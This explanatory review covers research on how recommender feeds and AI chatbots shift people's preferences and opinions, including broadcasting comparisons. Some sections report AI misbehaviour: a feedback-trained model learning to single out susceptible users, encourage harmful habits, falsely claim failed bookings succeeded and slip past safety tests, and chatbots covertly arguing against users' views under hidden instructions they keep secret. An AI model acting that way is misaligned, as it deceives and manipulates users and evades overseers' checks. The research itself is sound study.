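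Even clear evidence that users become more predictable would not settle whether a system had learned to change them. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using real records from Amazon and Last.fm. Their recommender systems learned from past choices and had no long-term goal, yet the variety of what each person consumed fell steadily over time with every system they tried. Feeding people's choices back into the next round of training was enough to cause this decline.

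Testing Russell's claim would take a different experiment. A company could train two versions of one feed that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, assign users to them at random, and ask people before and after what they want to see. If people's answers changed more with the long-horizon version, and shifted towards tastes that earned the company more, that would be good evidence that the system had learned to change what people want. Outsiders can't easily run this experiment because they have no access to the training.

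The effects on each person might be too small for such a system to find, but a feed with hundreds of millions of users produces enough data to detect effects that an experiment with 5,000 people would miss.

### Language models that learn whom to manipulate

Companies can also train language models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this might teach a model. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. After each round, they trained Llama further on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

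The experiments covered four situations. Users who wanted support for a harmful habit gave better ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip. It learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it told them less and less about the risks. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training.

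The smoking case is closest to items A and B. The simulation assumed that a user who tried the harmful thing would enjoy it and give better ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model gained by changing what the user did. The researchers admit this is unrealistic. In the other cases, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had.

In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers varied the share of users who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The most important result was that even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An inspector who tried the chatbot as an ordinary user would probably have seen nothing wrong.

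Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Removing bad conversations from the training data with another language model helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the trained model write out private reasoning, they found some apparent strategy, but mostly justifications for whatever the training had rewarded.

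This was an early result with a small model and artificial users. It can't show how many real people reward harmful replies, or whether a company's own checks would catch the behaviour. But it is another reason to distrust averages, because a feed might also learn to single out the few susceptible viewers.

### Why "do not change preferences" fails as a rule

No feed could comply with a ban on changing what people want. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, even random recommendations changed simulated users' tastes. Such a ban would also prevent teaching, since a film about how gears work may leave a viewer wanting to take her bicycle apart.

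One could forbid only bad changes, but then somebody's preferences have to determine which changes are bad. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would value the first one at −100. Watching it would turn him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions to each video, the total is positive by the third, even though he would have wanted none of them before he started watching.

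Whether we side with the first Bob may depend on what he is watching. If we replace the videos with opera and imagine a man who dreads his first evening of it and later can't get enough, the numbers stay the same, but the change looks like an education. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which preferences should count.

They compare eight possible goals for a system. Five of the goals differ mainly in whose preferences they use to judge the items. Below, V(p, x) is the value of item x to someone with preferences p, and the system tries to maximise the sum of V over all the items it shows.

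| Preferences that judge each item | Sum to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's at the time | Σ V(p_now, x) | Rewards turning Bob into a believer |
| The viewer's at the end | Σ V(p_end, x) | Permits any change she ends up approving of |
| The viewer's at the start | Σ V(p_start, x) | Resists changes of mind, including good ones |
| Those she would have had without the system | Σ V(p_baseline, x) | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
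| An ideal set | Σ V(p_ideal, x) | Somebody has to choose the ideal |

Engagement-based reinforcement learning roughly fits the first row. Using people's starting preferences also carries risks, though it looks safer. If Bob is already a believer at the start, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt. It may also change people to satisfy wishes they then lose. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life of poetry and, even though he hates it, keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

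### Measuring change against a baseline

Most proposed remedies compare the viewer's preferences with a baseline, an estimate of what they would have been under some other arrangement. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues measures the distance between the two paths as

D = Σ [V(p_now, x) − V(p_baseline, x)].

This is how much more the viewer values what she is shown than she would have if her preferences had followed the baseline.

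In the earlier example of items A and B, suppose the baseline is that the viewer's taste never changes. Showing B twice then gives D = (0.4 − 0.4) + (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5, while showing A twice gives D = 0. If the system's score is engagement minus w × D, B scores 1.3 − 0.5w and A still scores 1.0, so the system picks A when w is above 0.6.

The formula covers only the items the system shows. If a feed of cat videos destroyed someone's interest in the news, D would include the change in how much she values cat videos but not her loss of interest in the news.

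Another approach doesn't penalise change but removes the reward for it. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which uses causal diagrams to exclude gains that the system makes through the user's mind. Carroll and colleagues class it with the goals that judge items by baseline preferences:

Σ V(p_baseline, x).

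With the unchanging baseline, the second showing of B counts as 0.4, although the viewer's actual engagement is 0.9. B's total is therefore 0.8, and A scores higher. Subtracting D with w = 1 gives B the same total (1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8).

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from keeping people unchanged. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. However, a system without that incentive may still change viewers by accident, and its score would not reflect the damage.

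Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the total amount of influence. They write d for the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and with the baseline, and require

Σ d ≤ B and d ≤ δ at every step,

where B is an influence budget and δ is a limit for each step. Because the budget adds up distances over time, early changes cost more. If a feed shifts someone's taste by 0.1 in the first of ten weeks and the shift lasts, it uses 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 of the budget. The same shift in the last week uses 0.1.

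Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they may be from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of size δ. A regulator would also have to apply the formula to each person separately, because opposite changes could largely cancel out in a population average. The system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, for example, pushed left-wing users left and right-wing users right.

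All three remedies depend on the baseline. Suppose the viewer's friends love item B and would have won her over before the second showing anyway. Her baseline value for B is then also 0.9 the second time, so D is zero and showing B uses none of the budget. Under the objective that ignores gains from changing her preferences, the system would recommend A first and then B, for a total of 1.4. The same video and the same reaction now count as acceptable influence rather than forbidden influence, only because of a guess about her friends.

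No available baseline is neutral:

- **Her preferences at the start.** This treats growing up as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on her own, while a system that relies on an old model of her goes on recommending very little of it.
- **A random feed.** Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use this to approximate having no recommender system. But a random sample of YouTube's billions of videos would be mostly useless to any one viewer and wouldn't resemble her life without YouTube.
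- **A chronological feed.** On X, this would include posts from accounts that people followed because the algorithm had shown them.
- **A human alternative.** Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence.

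Viewers could also apply a baseline themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less each time they notice that their opinions have moved too far from where they began. This limits the drift, but if the recommendations stay far enough from their original views, these users eventually stop clicking. This approach also requires people to notice the drift and choose what they watch, which is a lot to expect of someone watching passively with autoplay on.

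The most cautious proposal, from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, would let a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would allow a change that the viewer welcomes both before and after. It would stop the system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, but also from talking him out of them if he already believed them. It would likewise stop a benevolent system from reconciling a viewer with the other political party if she would rather go on despising its voters. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too restrictive, but suggest that when no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

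## AI that talks to its audience or makes the programme

A feed can only recommend what somebody has already made. A ten-minute film about her own street might win the woman with the bicycle over to cycle lanes, but YouTube can't show it if nobody has filmed it. A system that generates material can make that film, and another if she loses interest in the first. If it can also talk, it can answer her when she objects that cycle lanes drive customers away from shops.

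Such a system can still use ranking. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. A second model wrote at least 12 possible replies for each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. X ranks posts in much the same way, but its candidates already exist and its score is based on likes and replies rather than changes of opinion. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale of agreement, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

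### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The test of ranked replies was part of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

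| Change to the system | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
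| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personalisation added less than a point in every version tested (last row), which is surprising because many people fear AI propaganda for its potential to fit each person. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests also age, party and other details. Argyle (2025) likewise found little evidence that tailored messages, or interaction with the AI, persuaded much better than a single generic message. However, any chatbot adapts to what a person says during the conversation, so the experiments show only that knowing about the participant beforehand adds little.

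The advantage of conversation over a written message is also hard to interpret, because somebody who talks to a chatbot for nine minutes probably reads far more than 200 words. The difference may come from the extra material rather than from the replies to objections. The rest of the evidence supports this explanation. Chatbots persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and instructing them to use facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

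About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the proportion tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points. They also estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one (16% of 5.6) in the average condition.

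Telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion, so the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades. They seem to appear when a model is pressed for more facts than it has. If so, a benevolent system could avoid falsehoods and lose little persuasive power, though it would have to make fewer claims.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that, in surveys of 19,145 people, seven models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. People's views of candidates seem harder to change than their views of policies. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute chat with AI moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100.

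### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known attempt to use this power for people's benefit. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over several rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The reduction lasted at least two months and also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

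In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show the 20% reduction and its persistence. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. Their replication matters because members of the original team took part in much of the follow-up work.

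That work has extended the finding. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans, with the largest drop among those who had been surest of it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports success even with theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk, before much evidence against them had accumulated.

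Costello and Pennycook (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied the method to test what it depends on. It still worked when they told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the conversation with one tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect. A benevolent system would therefore lose little by announcing its purpose, at least to people willing to listen. Since a single message can work, a viewer might not have to type anything.

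The same technique can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and participants trusted AI more after it had misled them. But large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory, and a later correction could undo the damage. Instructing the AI to make only accurate claims also greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

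### Against debaters and fundraisers

AI persuasion is less alarming if a competent person would be just as persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four experiments, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants in the UK discussed a policy by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was human. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

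| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

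So the AI won mainly by saying more, and participants were poor judges of what it said. Whether they felt a partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the partner's claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, but the result shows that the AI can affect what people do as well as what they say in a survey.

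When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI gave away no more of a second bonus than anyone else. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. A single conversation apparently has little effect after several months, so an operator who wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to its audience.

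### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these trials recruited people for a conversation about one subject. A viewer who lets videos run, or a worker who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, has not agreed to such a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary use.

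The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, long enough for people to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In one group of 1,422 users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in "one or two sentences", and only when talk of jobs, money or automation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

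| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant on the researchers' three-question index in their preregistered one-sided test. It is statistically indistinguishable from zero on the single question about $1,500 a month. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing over time.

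One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the subject because many everyday topics lead to it, yet after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income.

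But lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, their views moved by about 0.034/0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark is a weak argument, and a typical covert conversation included only about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

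Users also rated the service as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were a little less willing to keep using it. A more forceful argument would presumably drive more of them away.

### What this means for slow, hidden influence

The study is the best evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's views, one sentence at a time. It is equally discouraging for anyone hoping to use a chatbot to reconcile people with their political opponents by slipping in a kind word about them.

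An earlier test in the same project suggests that hidden persuasion can work when people spend time on the subject, and that the covert remarks had little effect because they were made in passing. Velez and colleagues paid their users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest, to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight covert weeks. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the difference was no longer detectable.

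A chatbot that has to seem helpful must wait for its user to mention money or work before it can bring up basic income, and the subject came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. A feed chooses the subject, so it can show a film about basic income after one about cycling on any evening, and a passive viewer will probably see at least the beginning. In the experiment on X, seven weeks with the algorithm switched on moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, about three and a half times the covert chatbot's effect in eight weeks. The two studies used different questions and different participants, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that choosing what people see may be a stronger form of hidden influence than adding remarks to what they asked for.

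The covert effect may fade within days. It was 0.10 standard deviations among users who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the previous week. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and these users chose when to chat, so the evidence is weak. If this kind of persuasion does fade that fast, a system that people use every evening could keep renewing it, unlike one that reaches them twice in two months.

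Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, without the persuasion training that the 2025 experiments found effective. They tested one issue, whereas a chatbot's owner could tilt answers on hundreds. Their users were adults who had consented to a study and knew they might meet persuasive material. The team cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows whether it lasted. The data are consistent with a true effect of 1 percentage point but don't establish it. An effect of that size would be 100,000 people in an electorate of 10 million.

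### Feeds of generated video

None of these trials used video, although generated video is the obvious way to bring such persuasion to people who don't want to type. A narrator speaks about 150 words a minute, so a ten-minute film holds about 1,500 words, close to the roughly 1,800 that the AI wrote in a typical conversation with six replies. A film could therefore make a similar number of claims. It couldn't answer objections, but the experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that this may not matter much if the film already addresses the viewer's reasons for her belief.

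In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated videos. Meta put Vibes in its Meta AI app, where people could watch short videos, alter them and share the results, and said the feed would become more personalised over time. A few days later, OpenAI launched Sora, an app in the style of TikTok. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed and had designed the app to encourage people to make videos more than to watch them. The ranking favoured accounts that users followed and clips likely to inspire their own videos. Users could describe in ordinary words what they wanted to see, and the app would ask them from time to time how it was affecting their wellbeing.

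Sora's ranking still drew on likes, comments and viewing, as other feeds do, and outsiders could not check how much weight the other aims received. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also offered an unusually strict test, that most users looking back over six months should feel Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, the company would change the app and, if that failed, withdraw it. OpenAI announced in March 2026, before the app was six months old, that it would close Sora. Meta kept Vibes running and was testing a separate app for it in early 2026.

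In both feeds, users generated the clips with prompts, and software then chose who saw them, as in an ordinary feed. A feed that generated each clip for one viewer, tried several versions and learned from her reaction would be closer to the ranked replies in the 2025 experiments. No published trial has measured how such a feed would affect viewers' opinions.

### What developers tell their models

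AI companies have written rules against the kind of influence that Velez and colleagues tested. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The versions published in 2025 also allowed political material for a general audience but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

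Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, deals with engagement more directly. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. Claude may influence people through evidence, sound argument and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

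The covert study provides a rough check on that test. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two models on the service, and its hidden instructions appeared under the heading "Private confidential goals". In simulated conversations, it argued the assigned side in 53 of 60 openings. The other model, DeepSeek V3.2, did so in 45 of 60 and kept the instructions secret when asked about them. Arguing against each user's opinion without telling them is hard to reconcile with the rule about disclosure, although basic income is a legitimate subject of debate and a business may reasonably give its chatbot an editorial line.

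Models seem better at refusing to promote obvious falsehoods than at avoiding subtle advocacy. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 refused almost every time, but several other leading models complied even though their usual safeguards were in place. A company's rules also apply only to its own models, and training can undermine those rules. For example, a small model trained on users' ratings learned to manipulate the most susceptible users.

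Velez and colleagues expect independent audits to help, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. But they would need to pose as many different users. The chatbot in the study argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor who averaged its answers across users might have found it balanced.

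## What educational and persuasive broadcasting has achieved

A chatbot that inserted remarks about basic income into eight weeks of ordinary conversation barely changed its users' opinions. Broadcasters have had much longer to try to influence people who only wanted something to watch. For decades, most viewers had a few channels and watched whatever was on, including material from charities, governments and commercial networks. Broadcasting therefore provides the best evidence of what well-meaning or malicious broadcasters can do with a passive audience.

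### How entertainment-education works

Entertainment-education puts a deliberate lesson into a popular programme, usually a soap opera. Some characters adopt the behaviour the makers want to encourage and benefit from it, while others reject it and suffer. The most useful characters waver, as a viewer might, and change their minds over months, while the audience gets to know them well.

The method arose partly by accident. BIT, a British company that studies behaviour, cites *Simplemente María*, a 1969 Peruvian soap opera about a maid who learned to sew and prospered. Viewers began signing up for sewing classes. Later producers tried to produce such effects deliberately. *New Dawn*, a Rwandan radio drama first broadcast ten years after the 1994 genocide, follows two villages that represent the Hutu and the Tutsi. A boy and a girl from opposite villages fall in love and start a youth movement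 for peace.

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, give three reasons why a story might succeed where a lecture fails. People will watch a good drama even if they would avoid its message. While absorbed in the plot, they argue back less. And a likeable character who does well sets an example. Rahmani and colleagues then combined 77 randomised experiments on film, television and radio drama, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. Most of these compared a drama with an unrelated programme or with nothing:

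| | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Field experiments | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| Dramas made to persuade | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Dramas made to entertain | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |

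The overall effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The field experiments are a better guide to ordinary viewing, and their average effect is half as large and statistically compatible with zero. That average is close to the effect of X's algorithm on political opinions, though the outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison. Effects were only slightly smaller when researchers waited more than a day before asking questions, but when they measured the same people twice, the effect usually shrank.

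Stories may not be especially persuasive in themselves. In 14 experiments comparing a drama with a plain message that had the same content, Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness. They suggest that the main advantage of drama may be that people are willing to watch it. This matters a good deal in a feed, where viewers can swipe away from a lecture in a second.

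### Side effects of commercial television

The largest changes on record came from programmes that apparently nobody had designed to cause them. In Brazil, the commercial network Globo made nearly all the soap operas, and the families in them were much smaller than real ones. Its signal reached different parts of the country in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) uses this to compare women who could receive Globo with women who could not yet. Women who could receive it were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year.

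The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. Patterns in the names parents chose for their babies suggest that the soap operas contributed to the effect, not just television in general. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that Globo had expanded first into places where birth rates were about to fall anyway. Still, Brazilian fertility roughly halved between 1970 and 1991, so a 5% effect explains only a small part of the change.

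Cable television reached Indian villages at different times. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed the same people for three years and found that when a village got cable, more girls went to school and women had fewer births. According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), women also reported more autonomy, found wife beating acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Some of these changes were as large as the difference between women whose education differed by about five years.

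Women may have answered the questions about wife beating partly according to what cable had taught them city people consider respectable. That explanation works less well for births and school enrolment. But births fell mainly because women waited longer between children, and a three-year study is too short to show whether they ended up with smaller families.

### Programmes made to do good

*Sesame Street* began in November 1969 and aimed to prepare young children, especially poor ones, for school. Some local stations broadcast it on VHF channels, which most sets received well, and others on UHF, which many received badly or not at all. So a child's access depended partly on a technicality unrelated to the family. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, estimated that good reception instead of poor made children about 14% less likely to fall behind the normal school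 year for their age. Boys, black children and children in disadvantaged areas gained most, according to Wellesley College's *Study Co-Authored by Wellesley Professor Shows Watching Sesame Street Improves School Readiness*.

Kearney and Levine describe their estimates of Sesame Street's effects on later education and earnings as generally imprecise in the published version of *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019). The programme cost very little per child, so even a benefit that faded after primary school would probably have justified the expense.

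*MTV Shuga* is a drama for young Africans, with storylines about sex and HIV. In *Experimental Evaluation of MTV Shuga*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco tested the show's third season at 80 sites in Nigeria by inviting people aged 18 to 25 to two film screenings. Some sites showed eight 20-minute episodes of *Shuga*, and the others showed a drama without the health messages. J-PAL's *Improving youth sexual health through educational entertainment* reports 4,986 participants.

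Months later, the *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and were about twice as likely to have been tested for it. Women who watched the series were also less likely to test positive for chlamydia. This is unusually strong evidence, because a laboratory test doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. Condom use did not change, so the women must have avoided infection some other way, perhaps by choosing partners more carefully. The results on violence against women were mixed.

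A recent trial in Egypt had one clear success and one near failure. For *Drama and Doctrine*, Mousa, Mohamed and Green (2026) cut a 33-episode television series, *Berry Leaves*, into three 90-minute films. In one, a girl dies after female genital mutilation (FGM) and a forced marriage at fifteen. Another shows the strain that repeated pregnancies put on two families, and the third tells an unrelated story about one of the series' characters. The researchers randomly assigned viewing sessions in the Luxor region to the three films and telephoned 332 participants two weeks later.

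Opposition to FGM was 0.19 standard deviations higher among people who had seen the first film, mainly because more of them now believed that the practice damages health. They were also 36 percentage points more likely to have discussed it with relatives, friends or neighbours, from a base of 28%. The family planning film had weak and inconsistent effects. In Luxor, this might be because 83% of participants already approved of contraception after a first child, which left little room for change. But the film did little better in Sohag, a poorer region where only 53% approved.

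The Luxor estimates call for some caution because women made up 95% of those who saw the FGM film but only 48% of those who saw the unrelated story. Mousa and colleagues adjusted for this and mostly compared the FGM group with the other two combined, but the imbalance is still a concern. The results from Sohag, where 595 people took part and the interviews came seven months later, make the main finding more credible.

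### Private beliefs and public norms

Viewers in the Egyptian trial, like those of *Shuga*, seem mostly to have learned facts. A programme can also change what people think their neighbours do or approve of, and the best-known evidence for this comes from *New Dawn*. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, matched 12 Rwandan communities in pairs and chose 40 adults in each. For a year, one community in each pair gathered monthly to hear four episodes of *New Dawn* while the other heard a drama about health, and nearly everyone kept coming.

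On seven statements about violence, intermarriage and trauma, *New Dawn* did not move listeners' beliefs in the direction its makers wanted. Listeners became slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. But they were more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that it is not naive to trust, and that people should talk about painful experiences. For someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of listening to *New Dawn* would have lowered that chance to roughly 40%.

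The researchers also observed how people behaved. At a farewell party, they gave each community a stereo and tapes to share and quietly recorded the discussion. Groups that had followed *New Dawn* dissented more openly and cooperated more.

Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms but mostly did not change personal beliefs. The distinction is not entirely clear, because her analysis counts "It is naive to trust" as a norm when it could equally be called an opinion. All participants agreed about equally that there was mistrust in their own community, so the drama had not persuaded them that their neighbours had changed.

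Arias (2019) tested whether an hour-long audio soap opera about violence against women affected people differently when they heard it in public rather than privately. According to Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms*, the study took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Mexico. Private listening had no detectable effect. Public listening increased rejection of the violence and support for equality, but it also made people more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline.

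A public broadcast adds common knowledge, meaning that each listener knows what the others have heard and knows that the others know this too. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers come to oppose a custom, but each will refuse to follow it only if she expects at least half the village to refuse. If all 60 changed their minds alone at home, each might assume she is unusual, and nobody would refuse. If they heard the same programme over a loudspeaker and saw their neighbours nodding, all 60 might refuse, even though their private opinions would be the same as if they had listened alone.

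Other studies give this explanation less support. At some of the *Shuga* sites, viewers also saw material about the values and beliefs of their peers, which made no significant difference. The Egyptian film got people talking but didn't change how much support for FGM they perceived around them. In the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues combined, the average effect on norms was tiny, although only eight studies measured it. Common knowledge probably matters most when acting alone is risky, as with marrying across an ethnic divide, and less for something like an HIV test, which people can take without knowing what their neighbours think.

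### The same means used for harm

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s and at first showed only light entertainment. Berlusconi entered politics in 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that could receive the network before 1985 with otherwise similar places that got it later. His party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the places with early access, and the difference lasted for five elections.

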